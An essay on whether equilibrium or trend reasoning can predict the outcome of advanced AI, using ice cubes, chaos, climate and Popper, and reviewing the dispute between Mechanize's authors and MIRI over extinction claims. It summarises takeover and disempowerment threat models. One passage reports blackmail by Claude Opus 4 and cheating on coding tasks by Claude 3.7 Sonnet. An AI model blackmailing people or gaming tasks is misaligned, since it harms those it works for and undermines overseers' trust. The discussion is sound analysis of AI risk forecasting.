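# Can equilibria or trends predict the outcome of advanced AI development?

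## Two ways to predict an outcome without predicting the path

People can sometimes predict how a process will end even when they can't predict how it will get there. For example, we can predict that an ice cube in a glass of water will melt without knowing where each molecule will go. Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) believe they can make the same kind of prediction about AI. They claim to know that its development will lead to outcomes such as the end of human employment, of human control, or of the human species, though they don't claim to know which company will build which system in which year.

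In a claim like that, the *outcome* is the predicted later state of the world, and the *path* is the sequence of events between now and then.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the ice cube example in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), their book about superintelligence, an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. In a passage that Quirk quotes in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, they write that in much of physics "we know where almost all paths lead", even though nobody can calculate which one a system takes. They call such predictions "easy calls". Adler explains in a review of the book that the "hard calls" are the dates, the methods and the order of events, where a small change in the world could change the answer drastically. Quirk's quibble is that the ice cube example makes the forecast about AI seem as certain as a natural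 law. Whether the forecast deserves that much confidence depends on the kind of reasoning behind it.

A melting ice cube illustrates two ways to predict an outcome without predicting the path. One person knows that the room is warm and that heat will flow into the glass, so they conclude that the ice will become water, but they don't know when. Another person knows no physics but weighs the cube every minute and gets 30, 28, 26 and then 24 grams. (A real cube would not melt so evenly.) If the trend continues, the cube will be gone twelve minutes after the last weighing.

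Predicting that the ice cube will melt because the room is warm is *equilibrium reasoning*, which means working out where a system must settle from the forces acting on it. Predicting when it will be gone from repeated weighings is *trend reasoning*, or *trend extrapolation*, which means predicting a quantity by continuing the pattern of its past values. Equilibrium reasoning predicts the end state but not when the system will reach it. Trend reasoning can predict the timing, but the past values don't show where the pattern stops. Continuing the same line to the twentieth minute, for example, gives the cube a weight of minus 10 grams. Both predictions fail if somebody puts the glass in the freezer, because both depend on the surroundings staying warm, though the person using the scale doesn't need to know that to make the prediction.

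### Bowls and valleys

Most of the vocabulary of equilibrium reasoning comes from the study of systems that change over time. For example, a ball released anywhere inside a bowl rolls down, overshoots, rolls back, and eventually comes to rest at the bottom. The bottom is an *equilibrium*, a state that a system stays in unless something outside disturbs it. A ball balanced on top of an upturned bowl is also in equilibrium, but a slight push will make it roll away and not return. A forecaster therefore needs a stable equilibrium, one to which the system returns after a small push.

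An *attractor* is a state, or set of states, that a system moves towards from many starting points. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Attractors*, a 1998 encyclopedia entry by F. Heylighen, defines it more strictly as a region of the system's possible states that the system can enter but not leave, and that contains no smaller region of the same kind. A region can contain more than one state, so a system can settle into an attractor and keep moving. A free pendulum ends up hanging still, but the pendulum of a spring-driven clock ends up in the same regular swing whatever position it started from. A prediction of the clock pendulum's long-run behavior would therefore describe that swing.

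If the bowl is replaced by two valleys with a ridge between them, the ball still comes to rest at the bottom of a valley, but which one depends on where it starts. The set of starting points from which a system ends at a given attractor is called that attractor's *basin of attraction*. Heylighen compares it to the land that drains into a lake. Rain that falls just across the watershed drains into a different lake. If the starting point is deep inside a basin, a forecaster can know almost nothing else about it and still predict the outcome correctly. Close to the ridge, a tiny disturbance can determine which valley the ball ends in. A forecaster must therefore show both that a valley exists and that the world is on its side of the ridge.

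The same reasoning works outside physics. The philosopher of science Elliott Sober discussed it in *Equilibrium explanation* (1983), with an example from population genetics that Pendergraft retells in *In Defense of a Causal Requirement on Explanation*. Some animals in a population have trait A and the rest have trait B, and natural selection favours whichever trait is in the minority. When A is rare, its carriers leave more offspring and A spreads. When A is too common, B has the advantage and spreads instead. The population ends at the same balance from almost any starting mix, so a biologist can explain the balance without knowing the population's history. The exceptions are populations that have lost A or B altogether, because selection cannot bring back a trait that no animal carries.

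Sober calls an equilibrium global if the system reaches it from any starting point, and local if it does so only from some. The more local it is, the more a person has to know about where the system started. Sober took equilibrium explanations to show that one can explain an event without knowing its cause. Pendergraft replies that these explanations are still causal, because they describe what constrains the system and which way it will move. For claims about AI, this reply matters more than the distinction between global and local, because it implies that someone predicting an outcome needs to know the forces involved, even without knowing the path. The forecaster also has a harder task than the biologist, who can observe the equilibrium and knows that the population reached it.

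Knowing where a system will settle doesn't tell us when. If the bowl is filled with honey, the ball comes to rest at the same place, but much later. A system's *relaxation time* measures how long it takes to settle after a disturbance. In the simplest case, the distance from equilibrium shrinks by the same fraction in every equal interval. The distance left after time *t* is then the starting distance multiplied by e^(−*t*/τ), where τ (tau) is the relaxation time. About 37% of the distance remains after one relaxation time, and about 5% after three. If someone jolts the bowl at intervals shorter than the relaxation time, the ball may never come to rest. A prediction about where a system settles can therefore be correct but useless to anyone alive today, because the system may take too long to settle or be disturbed again first.

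### Continuing a series

Trend reasoning predicts when an outcome will occur and can do so without modeling the forces behind it. The forecaster fits a curve to a quantity's past values and reads off when it will reach a chosen level. If the quantity doubles at a steady rate, the wait is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings remaining, which is log₂(target ÷ present value). A hundredfold rise takes about 6.6 doublings, or about 40 months if each doubling takes six months and 60 months if each takes nine.

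Forecasters can extrapolate a trend without agreeing on why the quantity is rising. But the forecast is reliable only if whatever has been driving the trend keeps driving it, and they may not know what that is.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not predict when advanced AI will be developed. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on the website that accompanies their book, they give the example of the physicist Leo Szilard, who warned the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have said that the first one would be ready for testing in six years. They also note that in 2021 the forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus expected the first "truly general AI" in 2049; a year later they expected it in 2037, and a year after that in 2033. This sixteen-year shift shows that a forecast date can be unreliable even when many people contribute to it. It does not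 show that trend extrapolation in particular is unreliable, because the forecasters could use any method.

### Four claims about advanced AI

Four predictions make good test cases, because they are prominent and rest on different mechanisms.

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that AI will take over virtually every job, because machines that replace workers are far more useful than tools that assist them. They compare humanity to a stream that barriers can delay but cannot stop from reaching the valley floor. They write for Mechanize, a company that is hiring engineers to speed up this automation.

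Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humans could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power, because competition displaces those who insist on keeping people involved. They think the loss could be "effectively irreversible" and could plausibly end in extinction.

Yudkowsky and Soares hold that if anyone builds a superintelligence using anything like today's techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. In Adler's account of their reasoning, such a system will have goals its makers did not intend, will achieve them better without humans around, and will be able to get rid of us.

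Forecasters who extrapolate measured trends predict that AI systems will reach a particular level of capability by a particular date. The forum post *Superintelligent AI is possible in the 2020s* makes the simplest version of this argument: AI models keep reaching the top of the tests people devise for them, and "if these trends continue" it is hard to imagine what AI will be unable to do in a few years.

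The claims about automation, loss of control and extinction are all equilibrium claims, but they rely on different mechanisms. Barnett and colleagues rely on physical constraints and economic incentives that they think every society faces. Kulveit and colleagues rely on selection, arguing that firms and states that keep humans in charge fall behind those that do not. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on an AI system that steers towards an outcome. Their favourite comparison is with Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any human. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on their website, they point out that they could not predict its moves in a game against them but could easily predict the winner. Stockfish reaches checkmate by finding moves that lead there whatever its opponent does, whereas ice melts without anything choosing the steps. The prediction about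 AI is only as good as the reasons for thinking that a future system would be in a comparable position.

A general maxim will not settle this. *Book Review*, a long discussion of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, quotes their version: "Pathways are harder to predict than endpoints." That may well be true of many systems, but people who reason towards endpoints have reached some that are very hard to reconcile. Barnett and colleagues expect full automation to bring abundance and much longer lives, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect human extinction. Seven weeks after declaring the future already written, the Mechanize authors published *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), complaining that Yudkowsky and Soares's book lacks the evidence its title would lead a reader to expect.

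### Why it matters whether the outcome is settled

If an outcome is settled, people can influence only when it arrives. Barnett and colleagues conclude that the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to bring it about. They favor hastening it, partly because of the medical cures they expect from it. A twenty-year delay would matter a great deal to someone who is ill now or who wants time to prepare. But on this view, a campaign to keep human work permanently is wasted effort.

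Yudkowsky and Soares use equilibrium reasoning but want nearly the opposite. The outcome they predict follows only if somebody builds superintelligence, so they ask for an international treaty that would restrict research on it, monitor the most powerful AI chips, and limit the publication of methods that would bring it closer. Adler reports that they would still like humanity to build superintelligence in the coming decades, once people have learned how to direct its goals. They think that the world is not yet committed to either course. Barnett and colleagues think that it has been moving toward advanced AI for centuries, and that a country which refuses the technology will fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues are somewhere in between. They propose ways to slow or avert the loss of human influence, but admit that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

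Adler is not sure that Yudkowsky and Soares are right, but argues that even a 1–2% chance of everyone's death is an outlandish risk to tolerate if anything can be done about it. The argument therefore depends on whether anything can be done, and people can be wrong about that in either direction. They may spend money and effort on a barrier that only delays an outcome they wrongly think is open. If they wrongly believe the outcome is settled, they will give up a real choice, and if enough people do the same, the prediction may come true for that reason alone. A company whose business is automation has an interest in the belief that nobody can prevent automation, which is a reason to check the belief but does not make it false.

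The dated claim bears on action in a simpler way, since the date fixes how long people have to prepare.

For a reader who has to judge a claim of either kind, these are the questions to ask, in order:

1. What exactly does the claim predict, how coarsely, and for when?
2. Does anything make the system settle?
3. Would different histories reach the same technology?
4. Does competition force the outcome?
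5. Would an AI system's goal fix the outcome?
6. Would the outcome last once it had arrived?
7. How far can a forecaster extend the trend, and with what range of error?
8. Will the trend change its own causes?
9. How well have past forecasts of each kind turned out?

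## State what is predicted, how coarsely and for when

A claim such as "AI will take over all human work" is too vague to test. A testable forecast specifies a quantity, how finely it is predicted, a date, and the condition under which the prediction holds. For example, a forecaster might predict that if no major economy bans AI systems that could replace workers, fewer than 5% of adults will have a paid job in 2070 (the numbers are invented). This forecast sets a threshold for the share of all adults with a paid job, which is coarser than giving a figure for every occupation.

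Naming the quantity to be predicted is often the hardest part. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that we may not know whether anyone has built "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most of what people can do), even after the fact, because the concept is too vague. The loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear is at least as hard to measure, since a parliament could keep voting on every law long after it had stopped deciding anything.

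Coarser predictions are less likely to be wrong but usually less useful. The economy of 2100 will almost certainly differ from today's, but knowing that helps nobody. A coarse prediction is still useful if it distinguishes between futures that people would want to choose between. A prediction of human extinction, for example, leaves out how, where and by which system it would happen, but the extinction itself would matter more than any of those details.

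The extinction claim has been made precise in this way. In May 2024 MIRI (2024), the research institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, a plan aimed at shutting down the development of the most advanced AI. In the discussion under the post on the forum LessWrong, Matthew Barnett, one of the Mechanize authors, wrote that several people at MIRI seemed to put the chance of human extinction from AI in this century above 80% unless the world paused AI development. He put it below 20%. Both positions have an outcome, a date, a condition and a probability, so it is clear what the two sides disagree about, but nobody can score them until the century ends.

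### Averages can be predictable when details are not

The logistic map, a simple model of a population, shows how the level of detail affects how far ahead anyone can predict. Let *x* be the size of the population as a fraction of the largest possible one. Next year's value is *r* × *x* × (1 − *x*), where *r* is a fixed number that sets how fast the population grows. With *r* = 3.9, the values jump around with no regular pattern. These are two populations whose starting values differ by one millionth:

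| Step | Started at 0.200000 | Started at 0.200001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0980 | 0.0979 |
| 20 | 0.293 | 0.332 |
| 25 | 0.737 | 0.417 |
| 30 | 0.888 | 0.253 |

By step 30, knowing one population no longer helps us estimate the other. Mathematicians call a system chaotic when it magnifies small differences like this. The gap grows by roughly two thirds per step on average, so measuring the starting population a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about 14 steps.

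But both populations average about 0.6 over many thousands of steps, and so does a population with almost any other start. The average does change with *r*. With *r* = 2, for example, every population settles at 0.5. Someone who knows only *r* can therefore predict the average but not the value at step 30.

In *Climatic Predictability*, Lorenz (1975) reported that small errors in computer models of the atmosphere double about every two to four days, and concluded that day-to-day weather forecasts seem to have an absolute limit of a few weeks. Climate, which he defined as the statistics of the weather over a long span, might be predictable further ahead. He suggested that annual averages could conceivably be predictable two years ahead but not ten, and ten-year averages twenty years ahead but not a hundred.

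Lorenz distinguished two kinds of climate prediction. A prediction of the first kind follows the climate forward in time from its current state, for example to find out whether the next century will be colder than this one. *Weather, Climate and the Nature of Predictability* illustrates this with a small model, also by Lorenz, whose attractor has two lobes. A small error in measuring the model's present state can eventually put the forecast in the wrong lobe.

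A prediction of the second kind concerns how the climate would respond to a fixed outside condition, such as twice as much carbon dioxide in the air. Lorenz pointed out that this becomes a forecast of what will happen only if someone also predicts that the carbon dioxide will double. For the same reason, one LessWrong commenter doubted that anyone can predict the climate of 2100, since a real forecast would have to allow for nuclear fusion, geoengineering and AIs that alter the atmosphere. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is likewise conditional on someone building a superintelligence, and how likely that is remains a separate question.

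Fixed conditions don't always determine even the long-run average. Lorenz distinguished systems with only one possible long-run climate from systems with two or more, where chance may decide which one prevails. He did not know which kind the Earth is. Some of the simplest climate models have two steady states under the same conditions, one like an ice age and one like the present. So a condition that is sure to last, as competition between companies might be, can still allow more than one outcome.

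### The radioactive atom

The climate comparison only partly fits claims about AI, because a climate is an average over many days and humanity would build its first superintelligence only once. Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion offered a closer comparison, a single radioactive atom, as a "very dumb example".

Suppose the atom has a half-life of one minute, so however long it has already lasted, it has a 50% chance of decaying in the next minute. The chance that it hasn't decayed after *t* minutes is 2^(−*t*), which is about one in a thousand after ten minutes and about one in a billion billion after an hour. Its state an hour from now is therefore much easier to predict than its state a minute from now.

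This works because we know the rate of decay, the rate stays constant, and the atom has only one state to end up in. If we thought the half-life was equally likely to be a minute or a century, the chance that the atom had decayed after an hour would be only about 50%. And some atoms can decay in more than one way. Bismuth-212, which has a half-life of about an hour, turns into polonium about 64% of the time and into thallium the other 36%. Waiting longer doesn't help anyone guess which of the two it will turn into. (Both soon decay into the same stable form of lead, so the atom's state a day later is easy to predict again.)

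For advanced AI, nobody knows the rate, and people disagree about how many final states there are. If the yearly chance that someone builds a superintelligence doesn't fall towards zero, somebody will almost certainly build one eventually. That is a good reason to think it is easier to predict whether superintelligence will exist by a late date than by an early one. It doesn't help predict whether humans will survive it.

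### Should someone who predicts the end also predict the middle?

Barnett's main complaint in the 2024 discussion was that MIRI's researchers rarely predict anything new about the years before the catastrophe they expect. If they understand AI well enough to be confident of extinction, he argued, they should be able to make predictions that let other people check their understanding. Yudkowsky's answer was that endpoints are easier to predict than intermediate points, but Barnett called this a "cop-out" that reverses the usual pattern in forecasting.

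Another commenter thought the answer was standard, since people can make reasonable predictions about the climate in 2100 but not about the weather in two months. Someone objected that this compares an average with a single value, and that the climate of 2040 is no harder to predict than the climate of 2100. The commenter replied with the example of the Gulf Stream. If it will collapse some time between now and 2095, with 2050 as the median date, it is more than 95% likely to be gone in 2100 but only about 60% likely to be still flowing in 2040. The commenter admitted to abusing the statistics slightly, but I see no problem with the logic, which is the same as in the atom example.

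 When a change happens once and never reverses, the hardest dates to predict are the ones around the time it is due.

A harder objection to answer came from a commenter who argued that knowing about a later time usually lets people predict *something* about earlier times, though not arbitrary things. People with a theory about the climate of 2100 almost always make predictions for 2040 and 2070 too. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where telescopes will find it before then, though not what color it will be. Even the Gulf Stream projection gives a probability for every year along the way.

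Yudkowsky describes an apparent exception in his essay *Belief in Intelligence*. He first imagines a coin that turns over once a minute. The rule that gives its face after a hundred minutes also gives its face at every minute before that. He then imagines a friend driving him to the airport. He can predict that they will arrive, but not any of the turns they will take, because he knows that the friend wants him to catch his flight and can plan well enough to get him there. But he still has some expectations about the route. If the plane leaves in ten minutes and the car is heading out of town, he should start to doubt the friend's intentions or driving.

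Other commenters argued that a correct theory may give few early signs. One pointed out that Leonardo da Vinci guessed that people would fly, long before anyone had a working flying machine, because birds could. Barnett accepted this sort of argument for the claim that superintelligence is possible, but not for the claim that it is more than 80% likely to kill everyone. Another commenter argued that even a correct theory may not give the timing, and that the warning signs may not come before the point of no return. This commenter did make one intermediate prediction, that a fairly safe AI that can do many office jobs will probably arrive before a deadly one. But they doubted anyone would take their worries more seriously once it came true.

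They were probably right to doubt it, because people who expect AI to go well predict the same thing. An intermediate prediction that comes true supports a theory only if people who reject the theory thought it less likely.

### The charge that nobody can test the extinction claim

In November 2025 Barnett and colleagues made the complaint more formally, writing that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it has testable consequences only for future superintelligent systems. They ask for a theory of how training shapes an AI's motives that people can also test on today's systems. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand an existing hostile superintelligence as proof.

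Yudkowsky and Soares do cite today's systems as evidence. The online supplement to their book lists six kinds of bad behavior, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4 and cheating on coding tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both models from the AI company Anthropic. They think this is what we should see if AIs have "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues answer that all six behaviors are rare and distinctly human. They add that the theory would most naturally lead us to expect AIs that plot to kill everyone, and that people rarely if ever catch AIs doing this.

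This answer is in tension with the charge, because if the behavior of current AIs counts against the theory, then people can test the theory. The remaining complaint is about how Yudkowsky and Soares have treated the evidence. Their critics say they did not foresee that capable language models would be so easy to make friendly, and afterwards maintained that their theory had been compatible with this all along. If that is accurate, the theory deserves no credit for fitting the facts, but it could still be true.

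Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster whose views are similar to MIRI's but less extreme, objected to the word "unfalsifiable". Barnett had exempted him from the complaint because he has made many detailed predictions. Kokotajlo argued that a theory is unfalsifiable only relative to another theory that makes the same predictions, at least up to some date, and that the other theory is then equally unfalsifiable. In his view, someone who rejects the extinction claim as unfalsifiable should instead say that they found it less likely to begin with and don't expect any evidence to change that.

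Another commenter replied that the relation is not symmetric, because Jesus returning tomorrow would refute the theory that he never will, but his not returning tomorrow would refute neither theory. Kokotajlo answered that a day without his return is still slight evidence against the theory that he will return, as long as that theory gives every day some chance. Suppose one theory gives a catastrophe a 2% chance each year, a rival theory gives it no chance, and we find them equally plausible today. The chance of twenty years without a catastrophe is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, on the first theory and 100% on its rival. After those twenty years, we should consider the first theory about 40% likely, down from 50%.

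The passing of those twenty years is not evidence against a theory that gives no date or rate, or against a conditional theory whose condition has not been met. If nobody builds a superintelligence before 2046, we will have learned nothing from the absence of a catastrophe about what a superintelligence would do. Only evidence about weaker systems can bear on Yudkowsky and Soares's claim before a superintelligence is built, and they and their critics would have to agree in advance on what that evidence would mean.

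Mechanize's own claim about automation has a similar problem. If barriers can delay full automation but never stop it, no delay, however long, counts against the claim unless the claim includes a date.

### Declining to predict

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists who think AI will transform society gradually, as electricity did, decline to predict an endpoint. They expect 2027 to look much like 2025, but say they can't make useful predictions about 2035 or 2045. They argue that at the start of the Industrial Revolution, it would have been useful to think about what an industrial world would look like, but futile to try to predict electricity or computers. They also think people and institutions can still bring about radically different futures, in which case there is no single endpoint to predict.

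They do consider technical progress more predictable than its effects on society. Their example is Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 looks like*. They judge its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but its predictions about social impacts wrong overall, even about the direction, as Kokotajlo himself conceded. This is only one essay, but it suggests more caution about claims about jobs or human influence than about capability alone.

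Declining to look past a horizon depends on an assumption about how fast AI will advance. Narayanan and Kapoor see no need to look further because they reject "fast takeoff", a sudden jump in what AI can do, and so expect to have time to look again when the world gets closer to their horizon. If they are wrong about the speed, they won't have that time. But they have also made some predictions that people can check much sooner, including that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.

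### A sentence to fill in

A quick way to test any claim about the outcome of AI development is to try to write it in this form:

> If [condition], then [quantity] will be [range] by [date], with probability [number]. By [earlier date] we will see [sign], which people who reject the claim do not expect.

If a prediction doesn't specify both a quantity and a range, nobody will be able to tell whether it came true. Without a date, it can never turn out false. If it states no condition, readers can ask what people could do to prevent the outcome, and whether the forecaster is predicting that they won't. A prediction that names no early sign may still be correct, but the only way to judge it in time is to examine the mechanism that is supposed to produce the outcome.

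## Check whether anything makes the system settle

Suppose someone drops 20 grams of ice at 0 °C into 200 grams of water at 80 °C, in a sealed flask that lets no heat in or out. To predict the final temperature *T*, we need only two facts about water. Melting a gram of ice takes about 334 joules, and warming a gram of water by one degree takes about 4.19 joules. The heat that the hot water loses must equal the heat that melts the ice and then warms the meltwater:

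> 200 × 4.19 × (80 − *T*) = 20 × 334 + 20 × 4.19 × *T*

This gives about 65.5 °C. The answer is the same whether the ice is one large cube or a handful of crushed pieces, and whether someone stirs the water gently or leaves it alone. *On Principles of Emergent Organization* (Rupe and Crutchfield, 2023), a review of what physics can explain about how order arises, explains that this is because energy is a *state variable*, meaning its value depends only on the system's present state and not on how the system got there.

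Conservation of energy allows other endings too. The water could warm to 82 °C while the ice cooled to about −40 °C, with the same total energy. This never happens because, by the second law of thermodynamics, the *entropy* of an isolated system never falls. Rupe and Crutchfield treat entropy as a measure of how uncertain we are about the individual molecules, given what we can measure from outside, and object to the common description of it as disorder. In the flask, entropy rises by about 7 joules per degree as the ice melts and the water cools. It is highest when everything is at 65.5 °C, so nothing further happens.

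The prediction depends on six conditions:

- Nothing outside the flask adds or removes heat.
- One quantity, energy, stays constant.
- Another quantity, entropy, can only rise.
- Only one state has the highest entropy.
- The water settles in minutes, not centuries.
- The laws of physics stay the same while it settles.

If the flask is open and in a room at 20 °C, the water will be near 65 °C after a minute or two of stirring and at about 20 °C after several hours. After some weeks, it will have evaporated. So even for a flask of water, the answer to "where will it settle?" depends on the timescale.

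### Where physics cannot predict the end

At room temperature and ordinary pressure, graphite is more stable than diamond. Equilibrium reasoning therefore predicts that a diamond will turn into graphite. The change would take longer than a human lifetime, because strong bonds between the carbon atoms would have to break first. Diamond is *metastable*, meaning that it lasts a long time although a more stable state exists.

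The typical wait for a change of this kind is roughly *t*₀ × e^(*E*/*kT*), where *E* is the height of the energy barrier, *kT* is the typical energy of heat motion, and *t*₀ is about a ten-trillionth of a second. At room temperature, a barrier of one electronvolt (a unit of energy suited to single atoms) gives a wait of about two hours, and a barrier of two electronvolts gives about 20 trillion years. So even someone who knows which state is most stable can't tell whether the change will take hours or longer than the universe has existed if their estimate of the barrier could be off by a factor of two. Barriers only delay this change, and Barnett and colleagues say the same about barriers to full automation.

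Glass is hard to predict for a different reason. When molten glass cools quickly, its atoms stop rearranging before they can form a crystal, which would be more stable. Two pieces with the same composition, at the same temperature and pressure, can have slightly different densities because one cooled faster than the other, so we need to know how a piece cooled to predict its density.

Systems with energy flowing through them are even harder to predict. If someone heats a shallow box of fluid gently from below, heat passes up through it while the fluid stays still. At a critical temperature difference, the fluid suddenly starts to circulate in columns, often in a hexagonal pattern. Rupe and Crutchfield write that experiments closely match the theory's predictions of this first change. But if the heating gets much stronger, the pattern can break down too. They quote the physicist Harry Swinney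 as saying that "details matter" far from equilibrium, where no general theory predicts what forms.

Physicists have looked for a quantity that would do for these driven systems what entropy does for the flask. Ilya Prigogine proposed that such systems settle where they produce entropy as slowly as possible. Marsland and England (2017), in *Limits of Predictions in Thermodynamic Systems*, report that other researchers soon found counterexamples showing that the rule holds only in a restricted range. Rupe and Crutchfield call Prigogine's later work on "dissipative structures" a failed theory, and say that most people seem to have forgotten the arguments that refuted it more than forty years ago.

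*Heat bounds and the blowtorch theorem* (2012) develops a thought experiment by Rolf Landauer that helps explain why such a rule is hard to find. A particle hops between two valleys while a blowtorch heats one side of the ridge between them. The heat makes it easier to climb out on that side, so the particle spends more time in the other valley, although neither valley has changed. In equilibrium, the valleys alone would determine where the particle is likely to be, but in a driven system like this one, a forecaster also has to account for conditions along the route.

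Scientists have also misapplied equilibrium reasoning to a real experiment. In the early 1950s, Boris Belousov found a chemical mixture that turned cloudy, then clear, then cloudy again. According to Rupe and Crutchfield, he couldn't publish the result, even though he supplied the recipe, because chemists thought it contradicted the second law of thermodynamics. The law implies that an isolated mixture eventually settles, but the mixture can oscillate before it does.

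### Eclipses and revolutions

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict history the way astronomers predict eclipses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he saw scientific predictions as typically conditional: if X happens, Y will follow. To predict Y outright, a scientist must also know that X will happen. Popper believed that this works over long periods only for systems that are "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent", and he wrote that modern society is "surely not one of them". The solar system meets these conditions because empty space separates it from other stars and its planets repeat the same orbits.

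Roughly speaking, he called a system *stationary* if it doesn't develop into something new, and *recurrent* if it goes through the same states again and again. A single flask of ice and water isn't recurrent, since the ice melts only once. But anyone can fill another flask and check the prediction again, as they could with a recurrent system.

Popper also argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences it and nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow. Masrani's *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, an essay against basing today's priorities on forecasts of the far future, quotes Popper's own summary of the argument, which says that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Popper also offered a formal proof that the growth of scientific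 knowledge can't be predicted scientifically, which he credited to a suggestion from Alan Turing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the core of the proof is that no scientific predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results.

Popper himself thought that the argument rules out predicting historical developments only to the extent that new knowledge may influence them. This limit does little to help AI forecasters, because few things depend on new knowledge as much as AI development does.

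Yet people have predicted some features of technology. In 1903, 54 years before the first satellite, Sputnik, reached orbit, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky worked out that a liquid-fuelled rocket could leave the Earth. Masrani reports a broader reply to Popper from Max Daniel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Daniel argued that although social, economic and technological development all depend on new knowledge, it doesn't follow that we should do nothing about the future, and that climate policy relies on long-range predictions too. For AI, forecasters could extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to estimate when computing power equal to a brain's will become affordable.

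Masrani answers that climate predictions rest on physical laws, which hold everywhere and always, while Moore's law is only a trend that will stop at some point. This is a fair warning about extending a curve, but Popper's argument also bears on climate forecasts, because future emissions depend on what people invent.

Popper's argument rules out only predictions of a discovery's content. Someone can safely predict that next decade's medical textbooks will contain new treatments without being able to name one. Similarly, Tsiolkovsky showed that spaceflight was possible without knowing how engineers would solve most of the problems. Anyone judging a claim about AI should therefore ask whether the predicted outcome depends on what people have yet to learn.

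Yudkowsky and Soares deal with part of this by limiting their claim to AI built with something like today's techniques and understanding. If researchers discovered a reliable way to choose an AI's goals, the claim would no longer apply. Barnett and colleagues set no such limit, so they have to hold that nothing people learn about AI's costs or dangers, or about what they want from human workers, will change where automation ends up.

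Some philosophers think Popper dismissed laws of history too quickly. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites Hudelson, who argued in 1980 that Popper had shown neither that laws of social development are impossible nor that they are unknowable. Such laws may exist, but a forecaster who relies on one still has to state it so that others can check whether it has held before.

### The six conditions applied to AI

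AI development isn't isolated. Wars, elections and chip shortages all affect it. A forecaster can treat the whole world as the system, since little reaches the Earth from outside except sunlight, but the forecast then has to account for everything people might do, because none of it counts as an outside disturbance.

Nothing in AI development obviously corresponds to the energy in the flask, either. Because energy stays constant, we could calculate a temperature of 65.5 °C instead of only a range from 0 to 80 °C. The number of jobs changes, and economists call the belief that it's fixed the lump of labor fallacy. Money and computing power grow. Without a conserved quantity, a forecaster may still be able to predict the direction of a change, but will find it harder to predict its size.

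A quantity that moves only one way is more important, because it carries the system to its end state. Mathematicians call such a quantity a *Lyapunov function* if it keeps falling (or keeps rising) along every path until the system comes to rest. When Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream running down to a valley, the Lyapunov function is the height of the water. The equivalent in the economy is less clear. One candidate is the cost of doing a piece of work, which tends to fall if competition pushes firms towards cheaper methods. Another is technical knowledge, which people rarely lose. But knowing how to do something doesn't determine how much of it people do. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 now, although people still know how to build them.

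There may also be more than one final state. Human extinction would be stable because nobody would be left to reverse it, but that doesn't show that the world is heading towards it. A world with full automation and living humans might be stable too.

The relaxation time also matters. Suppose a society moves towards its equilibrium in the simple exponential way described earlier, while new AI systems keep shifting that equilibrium at a steady speed. The society never catches up, and ends up trailing by exactly one relaxation time. If laws, schools and careers take ten years to adjust, they will always suit the world of ten years ago. A prediction of where society will settle then describes a state it won't reach until AI stops changing or slows down a great deal.

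Finally, the rules change. People learn from what AI does and respond differently the next time. Unlike water, a government can read a forecast and change its behavior in response. AI systems may also take over some of the decisions.

AI development is therefore far from meeting the six conditions that the flask meets, but this doesn't make its outcome unpredictable. The conditions are sufficient for a prediction but not necessary. A living body, for example, constantly takes in energy and gives off heat, so it isn't isolated or in thermodynamic equilibrium. A doctor can still predict, without a general theory of driven systems, that a healthy patient's temperature will be close to 37 °C tomorrow. Doctors have measured many bodies, and they know that sweating and shivering bring the temperature back when it drifts.

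### What could replace the chemist's evidence

In the 2024 dispute about MIRI's strategy, one commenter defended Yudkowsky's maxim about endpoints with an example from chemistry. Chemists can easily predict the stable products of a reaction, but can barely observe some of the unstable substances that form along the way. Barnett agreed that in chemistry we have "strong empirical and theoretical reasons" to expect the chemicals to settle. But he had not seen a compelling argument that AGI leads to a specific, easily predicted equilibrium, let alone one that depends little on how people develop the technology. He added that even if there is an equilibrium, it would take more evidence to show that all humans die in it.

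This is a strong objection. A chemist can repeat a reaction many times, vary the starting amounts, and check that it reaches the same equilibrium. The chemist also has a theory for predicting that equilibrium, tested on many other reactions. Nobody can repeat the development of AGI, and no theory of its outcome has been tested as thoroughly.

The closest thing to a repeated experiment would be the same change happening separately in many places. For example, countries with very different governments all switched from telephone operators, who connected calls by hand, to automatic exchanges. This is some evidence that machines take over a task once they can do it more cheaply. It is weaker evidence that machines will take over every task, because the operators could look for other work.

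Another test is to see what happens when somebody pushes the system away from its supposed equilibrium. Suppose, as a test of Kulveit and colleagues' claim about competition, that ten countries require a human to approve every bank loan. If the approvals become a formality in all ten, even after regulators step in to prevent it, that would suggest a force like the one that returns body temperature to 37 °C. If the humans in some of the countries keep rejecting loans that the software recommends, and their banks do well, the claim becomes less likely.

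Evidence of this kind is hardest to get for the extinction claim. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, no one would survive the first full experiment to run another, so they have only evidence from weaker systems.

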